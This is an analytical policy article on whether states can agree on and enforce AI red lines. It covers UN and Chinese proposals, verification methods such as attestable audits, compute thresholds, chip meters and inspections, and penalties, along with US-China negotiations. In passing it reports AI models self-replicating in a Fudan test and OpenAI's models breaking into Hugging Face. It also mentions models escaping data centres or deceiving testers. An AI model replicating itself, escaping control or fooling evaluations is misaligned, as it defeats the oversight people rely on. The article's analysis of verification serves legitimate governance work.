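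Guterres repeated his request at the Security Council the next day and added that companies must be accountable too, as they are in aviation, medicine and nuclear energy (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). But he can't compel states to agree, and he leaves office at the end of December (allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026)), so a successor will have to pursue the plan. His record with such deadlines isn't encouraging. In 2023 he called for a treaty on lethal autonomous weapons by 2026, and in his speech to the Council this year he was still asking states to start negotiating it.

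### China's action plan and proposed organisation

China's own proposals for global AI governance give the UN a large role. The Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 supported both the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue. Safety was one item among many in the plan, alongside infrastructure, data, energy, standards and help for developing countries. The plan lists areas for countries to work on together but gives nobody the power to stop a model.

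On the same occasion, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation and invited other countries to take part, but he announced no list of founding members. Its announced goals, such as innovation and coordinated governance, do not imply a right to inspect a laboratory, decide that a developer has crossed a red line or impose a penalty. It could host talks on red lines and perhaps agree on standards. To enforce them, it would need a different charter, and Western governments would have to accept rulings from a body based in Shanghai.

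### Has the deadline been met?

With 26 days left in 2026, there is no international agreement on AI red lines, political or binding. The steps that campaigners hoped would lead to one have had little more success.

| What the campaigners suggested for 2026 | What had happened by 5 December |
|---|---|
| States endorse the first red lines at the AI summit in India in February | They endorsed none |
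| The UN panel publishes a brief on verifiable red lines | A preliminary report on AI's opportunities and risks |
| The Global Dialogue defines red lines in July | Talks on making national rules compatible |
| A General Assembly resolution invites negotiations, or willing states launch them | Neither; nine states signed the Paris Call, which does not mention a treaty |

The last big meeting of the year is the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. G20 members could in principle issue a statement on red lines, but the American hosts have just rejected new global structures. Britain leads the G20 in 2027, and its foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the Security Council that Britain would make control of AI central to discussions and seek a single set of global standards.

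When the campaign began, hardly any heads of government were asking for an institution that could verify limits on frontier models. A year later, leaders and ministers from some twenty countries were asking for one. The campaign may have contributed to this change, but that would be hard to show because OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face in the meantime, which could also explain it.

### Would an agreement without Washington be worth having?

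Supporters of going ahead without the great powers point to the landmine ban. Most countries joined, many destroyed their stocks, and for years even some governments outside the treaty limited their use of mines. An AI agreement could similarly settle definitions and tests that the United States might adopt later. It could also affect American companies immediately, because they want to sell their models abroad. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft signed the Paris Call although their own government did not, which suggests they would rather help write such rules than stay away.

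The comparison fails in an important way, because each country that gives up landmines makes some people safer whatever other countries do, while an AI model that escapes from one data centre can reach computers everywhere. The protection from an AI agreement therefore depends largely on the developers outside it. Costa Rica's co-chair told the July Dialogue that American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese ones 35 and the rest of the world 13. The United States also had about 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters. An agreement without the United States would not cover 55% of the notable models. If China then refused limits that the United States had escaped, the agreement would cover only 12%.

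Restricting access to foreign markets would not make up for this. Other countries could refuse to admit an American model that failed a replication test, but they would have no leverage over a model that its developer used only in-house. Participants in the Athens Roundtable considered coordination between the United States and China a prerequisite for any universal red line on loss of control, and these figures support that view.

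The landmine treaty also shows how a norm can weaken. The United States sent anti-personnel mines to Ukraine in 2024, and Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since left the treaty because they fear Russia. Governments that come to see frontier AI as essential to their defence might abandon an AI agreement just as quickly.

An agreement without the United States would be more useful against misuse than against loss of control. If China took part, the agreement could cover many of the strongest open-weight models, which criminals can download and retrain. Members could also require tests of whether a model could help someone make biological weapons before it was sold in their countries, and this would apply to American models too. These measures would be worth having, but they would not protect against a model escaping from an American laboratory.

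## How could one state check another's compliance and penalise a breach?

If an agreement on red lines covered American and Chinese laboratories, each government would want to check the other's laboratories. Baker, Kulp and colleagues explain in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that a state would have to confirm both that its rival has described its declared models and training runs accurately and that it has not left any out. Tests help only with declared models, because a state that has secretly trained a dangerous model will not submit it.

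### Testing a declared model

The least intrusive check is for a developer or national testing body to publish a model's test scores. This reveals few secrets, and any country could do it now. But if the model is closed, the other state sees only what the publisher chose to release. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief for the UN secretary-general, warns that self-reporting does not replace external oversight.

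Third-party auditors can question staff, read internal records and run their own tests. They also learn how a company trains and protects its models, which is information its rivals want. Audits within one country have begun, but even domestic rivals are wary of each other. Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI*. A Chinese auditor inside OpenAI would be much harder to arrange, so the auditors might have to come from a third country.

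*Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a way to test a model without handing over its weights. The test runs in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that even the machine's owner should not be able to look into. The developer loads the model and the auditor loads the questions. Neither sees what the other has loaded, so the developer cannot train the model on the questions. The hardware then signs a statement linking the score to a digital fingerprint of the exact model and test version used.

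This method exposes very little, but both sides have to trust the maker of the processor, which today would usually be an American company. A zero-knowledge proof would avoid this problem by proving mathematically that a calculation ran correctly, without revealing the data. However, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) finds that producing such proofs still takes too much computation to be practical for language models with tens of billions of parameters. Neither method can show whether the model recognised that it was being tested, or whether its developer is using a stronger model elsewhere.

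### What a large training run gives away

To find undeclared models, a state has to look for the machines that train them. Governments could declare where every large data centre is, who owns it and how many chips it holds, and other states could check the list against satellite images and chip sales. A declaration would reveal a country's total computing power and the addresses of sites that an enemy might attack, but not its model weights. States could exchange declarations as soon as they agreed to. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* concludes that, with serious effort, states could verify rules on AI development in data centres within a few years.

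Suppose states agree to declare every training run of at least 10^26 operations, roughly where California's law and China's draft export controls begin to apply. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, about 40% of the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, it completes about 3.5 × 10^19 operations a day, and a run of 10^26 operations takes about 2.9 million chip-days. The table assumes that each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and networking.

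| Number of chips | Time to complete 10^26 operations | Power needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 29 days | 140 megawatts |
| 10,000 | 9.5 months | 14 megawatts |
| 1,000 | 7.9 years | 1.4 megawatts |

A secret site for the fastest version would be hard to build. The chips would cost about $3 billion, at roughly $30,000 each, and only a few companies make them. The site would use about 3.4 million kilowatt-hours a day, more than 900 times the figure that *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives for training BLOOM, a 2022 language model. Infrared satellites can also detect the site's heat.

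A state could use fewer chips for longer, split the run between several sites, or carry it out in a publicly known data centre and claim that the chips were serving customers. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found that power readings alone put only a weak limit on hidden computation if the operator is trying to deceive the inspector.

Even a perfect count of operations would be weak evidence of whether a model had crossed a red line. In the Fudan University test, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B started a working copy of itself in half the trials. Training a language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in its training data. Llama has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so its training took about 6 × 10^24 operations. That is a sixteenth of the threshold, and a thousand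 chips could do it in six months.

Training compute is also an imperfect measure of weapons risk. A small model that specialises in biology may be more useful to a weapon-maker than a much larger chatbot, and retraining an existing model to stop refusing requests takes very little computing power. Developers also keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer operations. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that a state could verify a limit on training and still need a separate analysis of whether the limit addressed the danger. Compute thresholds are more useful for deciding which models to test than as red lines.

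### Monitoring chips and sending inspectors

States could monitor the chips in a known data centre to find out what it is doing. Nvidia's H100 already counts its own operations, but Nvidia designed the counters for debugging, and a determined owner could tamper with them. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop secure meters, and another four years to install them in enough data centres. If they began now, the meters would be in wide use between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms and found that those most useful for verifying a treaty were also the least mature.

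A chip that reports on its user could also be used for spying. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over suspected backdoors in a chip made for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that the chip had any. China would hardly accept monitoring devices that only American engineers had checked, and the United States would likewise object to devices that only Chinese engineers had checked.

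States could instead attach separate devices to existing equipment. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes one that would intercept every connection between a data centre and the outside world, so that inspectors could later check the operator's records against the traffic. The device would make it harder to move the results of secret work out undetected, though it would not prevent the work itself. A self-replicating model that escaped over the network would also have to pass through it.

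Inspectors could then rerun samples of the declared work on computers that both sides trust. If 1% of the declared pieces of work were false, rerunning 300 random pieces would have about a 95% chance of catching at least one. Inspectors would need access to code and data, though only inside a secure facility. Amodo, a hardware firm, reports in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* that it is building a pilot on a rack of Nvidia chips. Another company, Lucid Computing, is running a testbed where a government-funded team tries to defeat such systems and publishes both its failures and its successes. Amodo has an interest in promoting the technology, but publishing failures is a good sign.

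On-site inspection is the most intrusive check. Inspectors could count chips, examine cables, seal equipment and interview staff. They might also learn how a company arranges its machines and protects its models, and a spy among them could try to steal the weights. Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that physical access can often substitute for technology that does not exist yet. But inspectors would have to arrive quickly or stay permanently, because an operator can delete a model before they get there, whereas nuclear material can leave traces for years.

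Baker and colleagues expect that states could evade chip-based and external monitoring until researchers make substantial progress. They think whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence agencies are the most readily available methods, but do not know how well these would work.

### What happens once the weights are public

States can do little if they find that an open model has crossed a red line, because nobody can recall published weights. They can order websites to remove the files and cloud companies to refuse to run them, which would slow down people trying to get or use the model.

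Restricting chips does not help much either. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at four bits each, takes up about 500 gigabytes and fits in the memory of a single server with eight H100 chips. A criminal group could rent or buy such a server. A penalty might still deter the developer from releasing another such model.

### Dong's proofs and Wagman's brake

Dong Ting of Tsinghua University wants governments to build verification before they trust each other, contrary to the usual advice to restore trust first and then cooperate. Dong cites Cold War arms control, which relied on seismic monitoring, satellites and inspections.

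Shlomit Wagman starts from the same point. Wagman is a fellow at Harvard and chaired the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards on money laundering. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) proposes that the two countries agree on warning signs that would make developers slow down. Most of the penalties appear in an earlier article, *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing* (Wagman, 2026).

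| | Dong | Wagman |
|---|---|---|
| When to check | Before release, and continuously afterwards | During development, before a model gains a dangerous ability |
| What to look for | Writing attack code, spreading dangerous knowledge, deception | AI doing more AI research by itself, manipulation of tests, sudden growth in computing power |
| Evidence | Repeatable third-party tests; tamper-evident records of a model's actions | Assessments by independent expert panels |
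| Response to a warning | None specified | Developers slow or pause specified work |
| Penalty for a breach | None specified | Rising costs, while those who comply get market access |

Wagman's proposal fits the Beijing red lines better, because it would take effect before a model could replicate itself. But a foreign government cannot easily measure its warning signs, such as how much of a laboratory's research AI is doing, whereas Dong's tests need only a finished model and a secure place to run it. Dong is somewhat optimistic in writing that cryptography can already prove that something happened without revealing a model's weights. This is possible for simple records, but not yet for a full safety test on a large model.

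Wagman and Dong disagree most sharply over market access. Wagman would use it to reward compliance. Dong complains that terms such as "safety case" and "frontier threshold" have "quietly doubled as tools of industrial policy", shielding favoured American firms and controlling who gets into the market. A Chinese official who shared Dong's view would probably see Wagman's reward as another such tool.

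In a stricter American proposal, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute call for a coalition led by the United States and China that would restrict large training runs and dangerous research but let people keep using today's AI applications. The limits on training would be easier to verify than Wagman's warning signs, but they would have the same weakness as any other compute threshold.

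Some Chinese and Western researchers are now working on verification together. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) examine how the two countries could turn safety goals into specific claims that each can check by overseeing developers, demanding technical proofs or monitoring infrastructure. They say practical arrangements need more research and testing, and the involvement of public authorities.

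### Penalties that could follow

Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible and aims to make cheating irrational. Roughly, a state has a reason to cheat if *G* > *p* × *L*, where *G* is what it would gain, *p* is the chance of getting caught and *L* is what it would lose if caught. If the chance of getting caught is one in four, the loss must be more than four times the gain. A penalty that large may be achievable when the gain is a few months' commercial lead. But if a government believes that winning the AI race would let it dominate its rivals for decades, no trade penalty is likely to deter it, even if detection is certain.

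Conditional market access, the penalty in the Venice statement, would have little force between the United States and China. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in mainland China, so they have few sales there to lose. The European Union has more influence over American companies because they sell there.

Listing non-compliant states is closer to Wagman's experience. FATF has no treaty behind its standards. Experts from member countries review other members' laws and how well they work, and FATF publishes a "grey list" of countries that have promised to fix serious weaknesses and a "black list" of those it considers most dangerous. Banks elsewhere then check transactions with a listed country more carefully, which costs that country money even without formal sanctions. For AI, a listing might lead cloud companies, insurers and customers to demand extra evidence from that country's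 developers.

Wagman credits the system with changing behaviour on a large scale, but it has worked best on countries that depend on foreign banks. In 2016 FATF found serious failings in US rules on disclosing who owns companies, but did not list the United States. FATF decides by consensus, and the United States and China are both members, so an AI list under the same rules would probably never include either country.

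Chip export controls can hurt a large country, and the United States already uses them. Foreign data centres had let Chinese companies use American chips remotely, and on 19 November 2026 the United States brought in a rule restricting this. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre will supply Chinese-headquartered companies with computing power above a set threshold. Data centres that already do so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

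The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s. At the speed assumed above, 760 chips would need more than ten years to complete 10^26 operations, so the rule restricts far more than the largest training runs.

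### Can a trade weapon also be a neutral sanction?

The November rule depends on where a customer has its headquarters, whereas a neutral sanction would depend on what a developer had done. A Chinese company's supplier would still need a licence even if the company passed every safety test, while the rule would not affect an American company whose model had escaped. The Commerce Department's export agency, BIS (2026), says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions on sensitive American technology. BIS also says that the Treasury, whose secretary leads the AI talks with China, wrote the rule with the National Security Council.

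Washington has also traded these controls for other things. In November 2025 it suspended for a year a rule extending export restrictions to blacklisted companies' subsidiaries, and China suspended new controls on rare earths in exchange, as Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025) explains. In January 2026 it made some advanced chips easier to sell to China, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). None of these changes seems to have been a response to Chinese developers' safety practices. Beijing has traded its rare earth controls in much the same way, so its strongest economic penalty would look no more neutral than Washington's.

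World trade law gives some reason to hope that a tool of economic competition can also serve as a sanction. Countries use tariffs to protect their own industries, but World Trade Organization rules also let them raise tariffs, up to a limit set by arbitrators, to penalise a breach found by a panel. An AI agreement could similarly require an independent finding before anyone restricted chips, and set the size and duration of the penalty in advance. Baker and colleagues suggest that if a verification system can also be used for enforcement, several parties should have to approve any enforcement action. An obvious weakness of the WTO precedent is that the United States blocked appointments to the organization's appeals body until it stopped working in 2019.

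Relaxing chip export controls may be more promising than tightening them. China already has limited access to the best American chips, so it has less to lose from another ban and more to gain from relief. Baker and colleagues point out that if the United States could verify how exported chips were used, it could replace some country-wide bans with narrower rules and let its companies sell more. But Washington would give up an advantage over its main competitor, and Beijing would have to believe that the deal would survive the next US administration or trade dispute.

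In the arms treaties between Washington and Moscow, the main penalty for a breach was that the other side could stop complying too. The United States left the treaty on medium-range missiles in 2019 after accusing Russia of violating it. Either country could make the same threat over AI without any new institution. For a red line on self-improving or self-replicating models, however, carrying out the threat would mean resuming the dangerous work, and models in both countries might then escape.

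## Which enforcement models could Beijing and Western capitals accept?

No available penalty would reliably deter the United States or China, so an enforcement model that covers their developers needs both governments' consent. Brussels and London also matter, because the leading American companies sell in Europe and British testers see many AI models before release. The four governments' existing practices are the best guide to what they would accept. Their statements are weaker evidence, especially when a government supports something it expects another to block.

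### What the four governments say they want

China set out its position most fully in the Global AI Governance Initiative, which President Xi launched in October 2023. In it, China asks states to respect one another's sovereignty, opposes exclusive groups and technological monopolies, and supports talks within the UN on an international institution to govern AI. At the White House on 24 September 2026, Xi also spoke of a responsibility to "ensure the development of AI is always under human control". *'Under human control'* (The Business Times, 2026) described this as some openness to setting boundaries.

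Beijing's main complaint is about American export controls. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reports that Beijing accuses Washington of suppressing Chinese companies to build a "monopoly of the AI industry". This complaint affects how Beijing receives American safety proposals. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for slower AI development and for cooperation with China, but also for keeping chip restrictions. China's foreign ministry responded by condemning "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and the state-run Global Times wrote of a "Cold War playbook".

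The Trump administration accepts talks with China but rejects international rules. After the September summit, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", as Stan reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). Trump went further when he spoke to Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November. He called the technology "almost completely good" and said its bad elements needed careful management, but he opposed "any form of robust regulation or anything to control and stifle SI", according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which drew on White House pool reports.

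The European Union prefers binding law and would like other countries to copy it. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, its executive vice-president, Margrethe Vestager, said the EU was "spearheading the development of new global norms". The Act covers any developer that puts a model on the European market, wherever it is based, so the EU can apply some of its rules to foreign companies without persuading other governments.

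Britain relies on testing and voluntary cooperation, and still has no law on the most powerful models. In February 2025, Britain and the United States declined to sign the declaration of an AI summit in Paris. Britain objected that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance. It signed the Paris Call in November 2026, but the United States did not join.

### How the enforcement models compare

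In this table, "practised" means the government already puts the idea into practice in a way that covers some frontier developers. "Endorsed" means it has said it supports the idea, and "rejected" means it has refused the idea or chosen something weaker. "No known position" means its public statements don't make its view clear.

| Enforcement model | Beijing | Washington | Brussels | London |
|---|---|---|---|---|
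| Self-certification | Practised for in-house models | Practised | Practised, under supervision | Practised |
| Safety cases reviewed by a national authority | No known position | Rejected, if approval is compulsory | Practised in a loose form | Endorsed |
| Licensing or filing | Practised for public services | Rejected in words | Rejected for frontier models | No known position |
| Insider reporting | Endorsed for major risks in general | No known position | Practised | Practised under general law |
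| National implementation with reporting to other states | Endorsed for incidents | Endorsed for incidents | Endorsed | Endorsed for incidents |
| Exchange of testing methods | Endorsed | Practised with allies; endorsed with China | Practised with allies | Practised with allies |
| Foreign inspection of its own developers | No known position | Rejected | No known position | No known position |
| UN body with penalties | Body endorsed; no known position on penalties | Rejected | Body endorsed; no known position on penalties | No known position |

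Neither Beijing nor any Western capital has rejected self-certification, insider reporting, national implementation with reporting, or the exchange of testing methods. None of these would let a foreign government or an international body overrule a country's decision about its own developers. Washington objects to proposals that would allow this, and the other governments are vague about whether they would accept them.

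The EU comes close to reviewing safety cases because companies that sign its code of practice must tell the AI Office why they consider a model's risks acceptable. The office can challenge the explanation, but a company doesn't have to wait for its approval. Britain's AI Security Institute has published safety case templates, but no British authority can reject a safety case. Chinese regulators review security assessments before a public launch. The assessments consist mostly of results from content tests, and Chinese officials do not appear to have said whether a developer should also argue that its model is safe.

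Washington's mark for licensing reflects its stated policy better than its actions. President Trump's order of 2 June ruled out mandatory licensing, but ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls against two Anthropic models. The administration seems willing to stop a model at its own discretion but not to accept a standing rule that would require it to.

The evidence that Beijing would exchange testing methods is fairly weak. US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said before the Shenzhen meeting that he expected such an exchange, but that is an American account. The Chinese action plan of July 2025 supported shared platforms for safety tests, but a conference issued it, not the central government.

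The marks for Brussels and London on international bodies depend on what they have signed. The president of the European Commission backed the Finnish appeal for UN members to explore an institution that would "enable verification". This could be done with or without inspectors. Britain has asked for a single set of global standards but has not explained who would check that countries met them.

China's column contains no refusals, which probably makes Beijing look more accommodating than it is. As long as Washington blocks any UN body with real powers, China can support UN governance without having to decide whether to open its own laboratories to inspectors.

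### Is Beijing's support for the UN a readiness to be inspected?

China has accepted foreign inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which it joined in 1997, and they have since visited Chinese sites hundreds of times. It has also called for talks on inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention. Those talks collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft. Given this record, China would find it hard to justify a general objection to inspections on grounds of sovereignty.

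But China also refused an inspection that was more like an AI inspection. In July 2021 the World Health Organization proposed a second study of the origins of Covid-19 that would include audits of laboratories in Wuhan. A Chinese vice health minister said the plan disrespected common sense and China could not accept it. China had let an international team visit Wuhan a few months earlier, so it was not simply keeping all foreigners out.

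The two cases differ in ways that probably matter to Beijing. An organisation in which China has a vote carries out the chemical inspections, which are routine and apply to every member. The proposed audits in Wuhan would have singled out China over a suspicion that it had caused a disaster. On this evidence, China would be more likely to accept regular visits to declared data centres in every participating country than a sudden visit after an accusation. But states would most need sudden visits when they suspected someone of hiding a dangerous model.

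AI laboratories also hold more valuable secrets than most chemical plants. Chinese officials suspect American chips of containing backdoors, and would be similarly suspicious of inspectors who asked to see how a company trains its models. Beijing would need strong assurances that inspectors could check a model's abilities without learning how to copy it.

China also has reasons unrelated to inspection for favouring the UN. It has a veto in the Security Council and many partners among the developing countries in the General Assembly, so negotiating at the UN would give it more influence than joining a group that the United States and its allies had already set up. China's support for the UN therefore probably reflects where it wants governments to write the rules, and is only weak evidence about whether it would let anyone check its compliance.

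Nobody will know which enforcement models Beijing and Western capitals could accept until another government makes a specific offer. A useful offer would ask China to admit a UN team to one declared data centre in exchange for an identical visit to a data centre in the United States. At present, Washington would almost certainly refuse this before Beijing did. Beijing could also refuse, but it would then have to explain why.

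### Does Washington's refusal cover a narrow deal with Beijing?

EconoTimes' *Trump Opposes ‘Globalist Regulation’ of AI at APEC Summit in China* (2026) notes that the Turkish news agency Anadolu used the phrase "globalist regulation" in its headline about Trump's Shenzhen remarks. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) also presented them as a rejection of global rules. If that is what Trump meant, an agreement between two countries might still be possible. But the pool's quotation, which is better evidence than the headlines, has "any form of robust regulation", and that would cover a bilateral limit too.

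But Trump has not been consistent. On the morning of the September summit, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed (Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026), though Xi's remarks at the White House that day suggest otherwise. On 29 September, three days after both governments confirmed their incident channel, Trump said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI because it would hurt American companies (KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*).

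Seven weeks later, Trump seemed to have changed his mind. After meeting Xi in Shenzhen, on the same day as his speech against robust regulation, he told NBC, "We think it's good to have at least minimum guardrails." BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) presents this as an agreement between the leaders, but Trump added that they "didn't get into the definition". News Made Clear's *Trump says he and Xi want to work together on AI safety* (2026) also reports that he wanted to cooperate on safety rules.

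Trump usually argues that regulating American companies would help China overtake them. That is a good argument against rules that bind only Americans, but it leaves some room for a narrow deal, because a limit that applied equally to both countries would not obviously help either. His remark of 29 September suggests a different objection, that the country in the lead gives up more even when the limits are equal.

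How much Washington gives up depends on the limit. A ban on releasing models that help terrorists make biological weapons would require little change from American companies, since they already try to prevent this. In May 2026 Bessent was willing to discuss a protocol to keep non-state actors from exploiting the strongest models, as Lawder reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (2026). A ban on AI systems that improve themselves would be much harder for Washington to accept, because American companies hope to extend their lead by having AI do more of their research. Bessent said in the same interview that keeping the lead was "of utmost importance" and that the lead was why Beijing wanted to talk.

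Suppose the two presidents agreed to bar companies in both countries from releasing any model that had copied itself to an outside server in an agreed test. Each government would test its own companies' models. The deal would create no international body and admit no foreign inspectors, so Kratsios's objection to global governance would hardly apply. Trump could sign it as an executive agreement, without the Senate's consent.

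Both governments could sign the clause before either had a dependable way to enforce it. No federal law lets an American agency forbid a release on safety grounds, so the administration would have to use export controls again or ask the company to wait. China could refuse to accept a filing for a public chatbot, but it would need a new rule to stop a company from publishing a model's weights.

American history gives some reason to think that Washington would accept narrow limits if it kept an escape route. The United States admits inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention, but a 1998 law lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security. Trump told the UN in September 2025 that his administration would help to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Using AI to check on weapons is very different from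 letting others check on AI, but the proposal shows that he does not object to every form of international verification.

### Would either side accept the other's test results?

Bessent expects the exchange to cover how to test models and keep human judgement in command of them, so neither side would have to believe the other's results. In the same speech, he warned that the two countries' interests "will not always coincide", according to The Straits Times.

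A government could mostly believe a rival's admission that a model had failed a test, because the rival has little reason to invent a failure by its own leading company. A reported pass would be harder to trust, because the rival has a strong incentive to report one whether or not the model passed.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a Chinese official thinks there is a 50% chance that a new American model can replicate itself. The official assumes that Washington would always report a safe model as safe, but would also report a dangerous one as safe 60% of the time, through error or dishonesty. If Washington reports a pass, the official should lower the estimate to 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.5), or 37.5%, which is still far too high to be reassuring. If Chinese testers could repeat enough of the tests to cut the rate of false passes to 10%, the same report would lower the estimate to about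 9%.

The two governments could usefully exchange failed test results now, through the incident channel, while passing results would need some independent check. Testers on both sides can already run such checks on open-weight models, but closed models would require access that neither government seems ready to give. Washington accuses China of "aggressive, malicious" attempts to extract the abilities of American AI systems, so it would be reluctant to let Chinese testers send thousands of questions to an unreleased model.

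Aviation shows that China and the United States can rely on each other's safety findings without giving up the right to disagree. In 2017 their regulators agreed on procedures for accepting some of each other's aircraft certification work. When a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, China grounded the type two days before the United States did. A similar arrangement for AI would let each side use the other's results as evidence while still deciding for itself which models to allow into its market.

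The comparison with aviation is less helpful for models that developers don't release. Chinese regulators could ground the 737 MAX because Chinese airlines were flying it. They could do nothing about an American model that its developer used only in-house, even if they thought the American tests were worthless.

### Analysts who expect more, and analysts who expect less

Samm Sacks, who studies Chinese technology policy, thinks a formal agreement "may be near impossible" but is unnecessary for now. Sacks told ABC News that the two presidents needed only to create political space by acknowledging that AI endangers both countries. By that standard they have largely succeeded. Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, has argued that the two countries should build up their dialogue on AI because the need for cooperation is growing.

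Others, including the experts in Lim and Kok's *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026), see opportunities in cybersecurity and crisis management, where both countries are vulnerable. This seems right for attacks by criminals but is less clear for government hacking, since each country may want to keep the abilities it would ask the other to limit. After the September summit, analysts cited in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* saw no major breakthrough but valued the working groups because they could stop disputes from escalating.

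George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, is more cautious about the pace. He says in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) that the two governments could make progress more easily on farm trade than on AI or chips, and might start there to build trust. Starting there could eventually help the AI talks, but it could also give both presidents enough good news to postpone them. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, took a position somewhere in the middle before the September summit. It titled its article *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), but used the rest of the headline to advise against counting them out.

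These analysts mostly agree that talks will continue and that a treaty is a long way off. They disagree mainly about whether the two countries can make progress on safety while they fight over technology. The presidents got on well in Shenzhen three days after Washington announced tighter limits on Chinese access to advanced chips, which suggests that some separation between the two issues is possible. But so far they have agreed only on things that require very little of them, and an actual limit on a frontier model would be a harder test of that separation.

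The structure of the talks may make it difficult to separate AI from trade. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), the Chinese commerce ministry said that the September dialogue took place under the two countries' economic and trade consultations. This puts AI in front of senior officials who can make bargains but may not know much about models that deceive their testers. A new tariff fight could also easily interrupt the talks on AI. The current trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, though Trump and Xi reportedly agreed in Shenzhen to maintain it.

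### What could move each capital

Washington's most obvious offer to Beijing is relief from chip controls, but that would require discussing chips and safety together, which American negotiators avoided in September. Equal treatment would also help. Even if a proposal's safety measures are sensible, Chinese officials will probably dismiss it if it also aims to keep China behind, as they dismissed Amodei's. A serious accident with a Chinese model could change Beijing's priorities faster than any offer, particularly if it threatened public order.

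The US Congress may act before the president does. The Democrats won control of it in November's midterm elections, and the new members take their seats in January 2027. Three bills or drafts already propose compulsory testing and a power to block releases. But Trump can veto a bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, so supporters would need many Republican votes. They may get some, because the most far-reaching proposal, the SAFE AI Act, has sponsors from both parties.

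Trump could also change course on his own, as his shifts in position between September and November suggest. Pressure from the leading AI companies might persuade him, since he has presented his refusal as a way of protecting them. An attack on American infrastructure by an escaped foreign model might also persuade him, because he could describe limits as a defence against China. But a president who accepts guardrails in one interview can drop them in the next, so Beijing would have good reason to ask for a commitment that also bound his successor.

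Brussels readily supports binding rules, but it is less clear whether it will enforce them against American companies. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital regulations he considered unfair to American technology firms. The Commission may hesitate to recall a leading American model if it expects tariffs on European cars in response. An incident with many European victims would make hesitation harder to defend. Brussels might also resist a weak agreement between Washington and Beijing if they pressed it to accept passing their test as proof of compliance with the AI Act.

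London's position depends heavily on American goodwill. Ministers may fear that if Britain took the power to block releases, the AI Security Institute would lose its early access to models. Britain will lead the G20 in 2027 and could use the year to promote common tests without giving up much. It would probably go further only if the voluntary system failed visibly, for example if a developer withheld a model from the institute and that model then caused serious harm in Britain.
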